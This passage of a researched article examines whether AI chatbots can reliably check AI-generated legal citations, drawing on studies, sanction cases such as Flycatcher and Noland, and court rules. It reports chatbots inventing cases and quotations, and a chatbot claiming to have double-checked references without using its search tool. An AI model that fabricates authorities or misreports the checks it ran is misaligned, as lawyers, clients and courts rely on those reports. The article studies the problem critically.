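8 ÷ (570 + 8) ≈ 1.4%

Both checks approve the same number of real citations. The whole difference comes from how many fakes get through.

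The same calculation can be done with measured error rates, again assuming that 40% of the citations are fake. If GPT-3.5 approved an appeals case, there would still be a 35% chance that the case was fake. For references from real manuscripts, the chance would be 38% with Llama 3.3 and 16% with Gemini 3 Pro. With Mixtral it would be 42%, which is worse than not asking, because Mixtral approved a larger share of the fakes than of the real references. For appeals cases, GPT-4 would lower the chance to 3%, close to the result for the imaginary database, but those fakes may have been easy to detect, and GPT-4 also rejected a quarter of the real cases. So some models can be useful, but users have no simple way to tell how well a given model will do on a given kind of citation.

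In the illustration, 120 of the 150 citations the model labels fake are fabricated (80%), compared with 392 of the 422 that the database fails to find (93%). Schwartz's search for "Varghese" was a failed search of this kind. A missing case might be real but unpublished, but on these numbers fewer than one in ten would be.

### The same conversation, a new one, or another model

The worst place to ask a chatbot to verify its citations is the conversation that produced them, because the model tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers. Starting a new conversation removes that influence and is easy to do, but it doesn't give the model information it lacks.

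The wording of the question also matters. Dahl and colleagues asked models what a named judge had argued in a dissent, using real cases in which that judge had not dissented. GPT-4 accepted the false premise 69% of the time for Supreme Court cases and 84% for appeals cases. Asking a chatbot to summarize a doubtful case carries the same risk, because the request assumes that the case exists. The question about authors in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment also assumes that the reference exists, so they compared the answers with one another instead of trusting any single answer.

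A second model may help because it did not generate the citation and may have been trained on cases that the first was not. The CiteAudit results are a fair guide to how well this works, since those models mostly judged references they had not written. Even the better ones missed more than a fifth of the fakes. Two models have also probably been trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses. If neither has access to a record of decided cases, both may judge the same invented case plausible for the same reasons.

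### Giving the model documents

Retrieval means giving a model documents found by a search, so that it can answer from them. Legal research companies have sold it as a cure for hallucination. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put 202 legal questions to three such products, having registered the questions publicly beforehand:

- 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation.
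- 70 turned on a particular jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 had a false premise. One asked for a case allowing a pedestrian to be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight headed for someone's solar panels.

The products hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, with Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI at the lower end and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research at the upper end. A chart in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) shows that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% when given no documents. Retrieval reduced hallucinations, but by much less than the marketing suggested.

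Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it, so these are not rates of invented cases. When they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case in which a different judge wrote the opinion. A check for fabricated citations would have passed that answer because the case exists.

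The study also tested early products, launched between October 2023 and January 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution for that reason. The 17% to 33% range comes from the first generation of these tools, and today's versions could be considerably better.

Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 real computer science papers and asked for full references. With web search alone, the model produced a perfect reference 28.2% of the time and returned wrong but plausible details 6.7% of the time, such as "Manal Abu Hammad" for an author named Ma'mon Abu Hammad. Perfect references rose to 82.7% when the model could search DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and the software copied the chosen record into a file without the model retyping it. The experiment tested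 how well the model found references, not how well it detected fakes, but the result suggests letting the database supply the final text wherever possible.

A user also cannot assume that a chatbot has searched for a reference. When Shi and colleagues told commercial chatbots to look references up, the chatbots did not reliably do so, and it was unclear where their evidence came from. A newer chatbot with a search tool could claim to have double-checked, as ChatGPT did, without using the tool. The safest response is to ask for a link and open it.

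### Looking the case up

External lookup means searching a database of real decisions and opening the results, so it does not depend on a model's memory. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free version on CourtListener, a website run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. A user pastes in a citation and the site opens the matching case, if there is one. If the user pastes in a whole paragraph, the site looks up only the first citation. For entire briefs, developers can use a bulk service that compares every citation with more than 18 million in the database and flags those it cannot find. A connector also lets several popular AI assistants search CourtListener directly.

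"Varghese" should fail this check because no case begins at its address. The address given for "Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp." leads to a real decision with a different name, so a user who checked only that the lookup had found something might accept the citation. A search by name alone would mislead for "Zicherman", so the name and the address both have to match.

The databases occasionally make mistakes too. When Castel attached the text of "Varghese" to his sanctions order, Westlaw and Lexis both processed it as ordinary text and added links to its citations, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Within days they had replaced the text with an image. Both services have also sometimes linked a fake case to the real one with the same reporter citation. A person who opens the page and reads the title would notice either problem, but an automated check might not.

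A lookup can find the right case without showing whether it supports the argument. For example, it would confirm *In re Rimstat*, the real but irrelevant decision cited in "Varghese". Hicks states that Citation Lookup cannot detect this problem and that someone has to read the case.

Reading a cited case may not be enough either, if a later court has overturned the law it relies on. Magesh and colleagues caught Lexis+ AI applying the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The product linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that described *Casey* as good law. No court had overturned *Reynolds*, so a lookup would find it and a careful reader would see that it supported the answer. To catch the error, a lawyer would need to run *Casey* itself through a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each decision.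 Commercial citators require a subscription, and Free Law Project is still building a free one.

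## What have courts done when lawyers let AI check AI?

Among the lawyers US judges have sanctioned since *Mata*, three said they had used AI programs to check their briefs. None of the three had read the cases they cited. The judges did not have to decide how well the programs worked, because even a good AI check would not have excused the lawyers for not reading the cases.

In *Park v. Kim* (2024), another case about an AI-invented citation, the federal appeals court that covers New York said that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at the very least, to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on. In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026), Judge Katherine Polk Failla applied this rule to a lawyer who said he had put a brief through three rounds of AI review.

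The rule works only if the lawyer gets the opinion from somewhere other than the chatbot. A lawyer who read ChatGPT's text of "Varghese" closely would have seen that it was fake, but a newer model could probably write a more convincing fake.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

Flycatcher, a toy company, sued a group of sellers in December 2024 for trademark infringement and unfair competition. On June 20, 2025, Steven Feldman, the lawyer for a defendant called Affable Avenue, filed a brief asking Failla to dismiss the claims. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of errors. At least thirteen of the cited cases did not exist, and eight real ones did not contain the words Feldman quoted from them. MacMull gave him until the next afternoon to withdraw the brief.

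Feldman instead asked MacMull to "run" a new draft, which MacMull and the judge took as a request to check the citations for him. MacMull refused. Feldman then falsely claimed that he had already notified the court, and later referred MacMull to the professional rules on courtesy.

MacMull wrote to Failla on June 26, and she ordered Feldman to explain why she should not sanction him. His response came a day late and compared him to the scribes in the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal. It also argued that he had behaved better than the lawyers in *Mata*, and attributed a quotation about their "failure to be forthcoming" to Castel's opinion. The quotation is not in the opinion. Failla searched for it on Google and found it in a law firm's online article about *Mata*.

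In July, Failla warned Feldman that he must know how to verify a case on Westlaw "without the added benefit of AI tools." On August 8, Feldman submitted a proposed reply brief containing another invented case, "Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C." One of the two citations given for it leads to the middle of an opinion upholding a criminal conviction, and the other leads to a dispute over the regulation of pet stores. Feldman had meant to cite a real *Himmelstein*, a decision of New York's highest court that he had cited earlier in the case. He called the mistake a clerical error "introduced during a final verification of the citation string."

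Failla questioned him under oath on August 22. His account of how he had checked each filing differed a good deal from her findings:

| Filing | How Feldman said he checked it | What Failla concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Brief to dismiss, June | Ran arguments through vLex, then used Paxton AI as a cite checker, then "ran [the brief] through AI to check again" | AI invented cases and misattributed quotations, and he never properly verified them |
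| Response to the court, July | Used NotebookLM to confirm that what he wrote matched his information | AI produced the false *Mata* quotation from the start |
| Proposed reply brief, August | Listed the cases in a spreadsheet and downloaded them from PACER, the federal courts' records system | AI produced the "Himmelstein" citation, and he did not verify it |

Feldman admitted that he had not fully cite-checked the June brief himself. When Failla said that a quarter of his cases were nonexistent, he corrected her: "Fourteen out of 60 cited cases."

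Feldman offered two explanations for those fourteen. One was that AI had hallucinated them, and the other was that the automated check had introduced errors into his citations, which he had mistaken for corrections and left in. Failla believed the first and rejected the second, largely because it was incoherent. The second was possible in principle, since a language model told to correct a citation could easily write a new false one. But Feldman gave several inconsistent accounts of his research and produced nothing to show which citations had been correct before the check.

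The evidence that three AI reviews missed fourteen fake cases in *Flycatcher* is the testimony of Feldman, who, Failla wrote, "chose to give many answers, only a few of which were true." She never found that the reviews took place as he described them, so the case does not prove that they missed the fakes. She added that even if she had believed all of his testimony, he would still have violated Rule 11 by citing cases he had not read.

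The claimed AI checks also did not reduce his punishment. Failla objected to Feldman's "knowing decision to use flawed methods of legal research and cite-checking", his refusal to verify his filings, and his unwillingness to come clean. She wrote that her objection was not to AI itself.

On February 5, 2026, Failla entered default judgment against Affable, so the company lost without a ruling on its defenses. She left the amount of damages for later. Judges in New York's federal courts weigh five factors before ending a case this way: bad faith, harm to others, whether there is a pattern of misconduct, whether the lawyer corrected it, and whether it is likely to happen again. Failla counted all five against Feldman and gave particular weight to the pattern, because he had kept filing false citations after she warned him.

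The default judgment was far harsher than the $5,000 penalty in *Mata*, and it fell on a client who had not written the briefs. Failla relied on a Supreme Court precedent that binds clients to their lawyers' actions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* suggested that Affable's remedy would presumably be to sue Feldman for malpractice.

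Feldman probably had to pay too. Failla had allowed MacMull to apply for his legal fees. In October 2026, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reported that a New York federal judge had ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his AI use. The judge had already imposed "case-terminating sanctions" on him, and noted that he had given those lawyers the "runaround" when they tried to collect. Law360's summary doesn't name the case, but the details closely fit Feldman and MacMull.

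### Noland v. Land of the Free

Amir Mostafavi's use of AI checkers is better established because the court accepted his account. He represented Sylvia Noland in a California appeal over unpaid wages and commissions. APTA's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025), a packet of legal materials, reprints the Court of Appeal's opinion of September 12, 2025. Mostafavi told the judges that he had written first drafts of his briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and then run them through other AI platforms to check for errors. He did not read the enhanced briefs before filing them.

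Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated, though most of the cases were real. For example, Mostafavi quoted *Schimmel v. Levin* on the purpose of a rule about summary judgment, a procedure for deciding a case without a trial, but the opinion never mentions summary judgment. Only a checker with the text of the opinion could have caught this.

Because nothing suggested that Noland knew about the fabrications, the judges decided her appeal on its merits, and she lost. They ordered Mostafavi to pay the court $10,000, which they called "a conservative sanction" because he had acted unintentionally and expressed remorse. They gave him no credit for the AI checks. Quoting a Florida federal court, they wrote that lawyers "cannot delegate that role to AI, computers, robots, or any other form of technology."

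In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, James Mixon (2025) identified the checkers as Claude, Gemini and Grok, argued that the programs had "amplified each other's fabrications", and concluded more broadly that "AI cannot verify AI". Mixon is managing attorney at the court that decided *Noland*, but he was writing in a personal capacity.

The opinion lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as the tools Mostafavi relied on, but it does not record what he asked the checkers or what they answered. They may have approved all 21 false quotations, or caught others that never reached the court. Mixon's explanation, that the programs had no way to detect a fabrication, would be right for a model with no access to court opinions. It is too strong as a general claim, because some commercial models in the CiteAudit tests caught about three quarters of faulty references. At that rate, a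 brief like Mostafavi's would still contain several false quotations.

### Gauthier v. Goodyear

In a Texas case, the lawyer Brandon Monk said he had checked his brief with a product from a legal research company. He represented James Gauthier, who was suing Goodyear for firing him. Goodyear's lawyers could not find two of the cases in Monk's brief, and several others did not contain the language he quoted or support his points. According to *Litigation Roundup* (Casady, 2024), Monk ignored the problem in his next filing and asked to amend the brief only after Judge Marcia Crone ordered him to explain himself.

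At a hearing on November 21, 2024, Monk said that he had drafted the brief with Claude and checked it with Lexis AI, which "failed to flag the issues". Four days later Crone ordered him to pay a $2,000 penalty and take one hour of training on AI. Goodyear had put its costs from the episode at $7,521.26. eDiscovery Today's *Texas Attorney* (2024) quotes Crone as writing that Monk filed the brief without reading the cases "or even confirming the existence or validity" of them.

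If Monk's account is accurate, it is more worrying than Mostafavi's, because LexisNexis has the real cases and its software could in principle look each one up. But a tool that drafts or comments on legal arguments may not do that, and it is not clear which Lexis feature he used or what he asked it to do.

Another lawyer got two useful warnings from a Lexis tool but did not investigate them fully. In a sworn statement, the *Iovino Declaration*, he described drafting with Claude 3 Opus and then running a Lexis add-in for Microsoft Office that builds a table of the cases cited. The add-in marked two cases as not found. He searched for them by name and found that both were real, but he did not notice that Claude had given them the wrong Westlaw numbers. The add-in missed a third mistake, a citation that led to an earlier opinion in the same case.

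### Do any rules mention AI checking?

A few court orders rule out using AI to check AI, and the clearest is also one of the oldest. On May 30, 2023, nine days before the *Mata* sanctions hearing, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in northern Texas issued a standing order, which sets rules for everyone who appears before a judge. It was the first such order on generative AI, according to *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary*, an article that questions the need for these orders. Starr required lawyers to certify either that AI had drafted none of a filing or that someone had checked the AI's text for accuracy. Reason's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* quotes the standard for that check: "using print reporters or traditional legal databases, by a human being." A second chatbot would not qualify as either the source or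 the checker.

Later orders tend to be vaguer. In July 2026, Crone issued one for her own court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Standing Order MC-11* (2026). It requires anyone who uses AI to help draft a pleading to disclose it and certify that they have "independently verified the accuracy" of the AI-assisted parts, but it does not mention AI checkers. Crone seems very unlikely to accept one as independent verification after *Gauthier*, but a lawyer who read only the order might think a different company's chatbot was independent enough.

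Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes a rule from Magistrate Judge Arlene Lindsay that comes closer to settling whether lawyers can leave the checking to AI. The filer must certify that "the person has checked the accuracy" of anything AI drafted.

The *Court's Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, takes the strictest approach and bans the use of AI to prepare filings. It exempts information from legal search engines such as Westlaw and LexisNexis, and from general ones such as Google. That distinction has become hard to apply because Westlaw and LexisNexis now sell their own AI assistants.

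At least one judge requires a software check. *Internal Chambers Rules re Use of GenAI* (2025), from Judge Goddard's chambers, requires anyone submitting a draft order to the judge to run it through "a brief checking tool, such as Westlaw Quick Check", to confirm that it contains no hallucinated authorities. The same rules make that person responsible for reviewing and verifying AI output. Requiring both is probably the most sensible position, because software can catch a fake that a tired reader overlooks, and no one is excused from the reading.

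Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), lawyers must independently verify AI output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task, and should review citations before submitting them to a court. The opinion does not specifically address using one AI program to verify another. Its flexible standard leaves room for automated checks in some legal work, but probably not as a replacement for reading the cases cited in a brief.

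### The lawyers' side

Feldman's best argument was about the cost of legal research. He had used Casetext, a research service with a large collection of cases, until Thomson Reuters bought it and merged it into Westlaw, and he then dropped his subscription because of the "prohibitive cost". He told Failla that judges should not assume everyone has access to the "walled garden[s] of Westlaw or Lexis."

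This point has some merit. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* describes Feldman as a solo practitioner, and Schwartz's firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account. Many decisions never appear in the printed volumes, and a Westlaw number is little use to someone without Westlaw. Crone's 2026 order acknowledges that AI can be especially helpful to people who represent themselves and lack resources, but holds them to the same certification requirement as lawyers.

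Failla agreed that access was a real problem but called it a red herring in Feldman's case. The *Himmelstein* decision he had meant to cite was published, and several earlier briefs in the case gave its correct citation. He admitted that he could use Westlaw and Lexis at a bar association library, but said he had not had time to go there before filing the June brief. She replied to both excuses that if he "could not verify a citation, he should not have cited it." A lawyer with a small budget can follow that rule, though it may mean citing fewer cases than the other side.

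Mostafavi said that he had not known AI could fabricate legal authority, and he argued that the errors were isolated and his legal points sound. The judges believed that he had not known, but pointed to more than two years of press coverage and court decisions, and to State Bar of California guidance from November 2023. They did not accept that errors in nearly every quotation were isolated. When he argued that other, uncited cases might support him, they replied that finding those cases was his job. Mixon also quotes Mostafavi's prediction that, as lawyers adopt AI, "we're going to have some victims".

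### How many cases are there?

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains the best-known database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It listed 116 cases on May 25, 2025, and 168 a little later, as Willison noted in *Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw*. It had about 712 by December 2025 and 2,184 by October 10, 2026. It grew by roughly five cases a day over those last ten months, which fits Charlotin's remark, quoted by Mixon, that the cases had gone from "a few cases a month" to "a few cases a day". Some of the growth may come from older decisions that Charlotin added late.

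The database includes people representing themselves and filings outside the United States, as Vaquill AI's *AI hallucination sanctions tracker* points out, so it is not a count of careless American lawyers.

It also cannot give an error rate for AI tools, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. The 2,184 decisions would amount to about 0.2% of a million such filings, but 11% of 20,000. A rising total could mean that the tools are getting worse, but it could equally mean that more people are using them or that judges and opponents are checking more carefully.

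Unnoticed fakes are missing too. In *Noland*, the opposing lawyers apparently did not spot the fabrications until the court raised them. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case that APTA also reprints, a trial judge issued an order that relied on nonexistent cases, and the Court of Appeals vacated it in June 2025.

When an AI check catches an invented case and the lawyer deletes it, no judge writes an opinion about it. Court decisions therefore show that AI checks can fail, but not how often they do.
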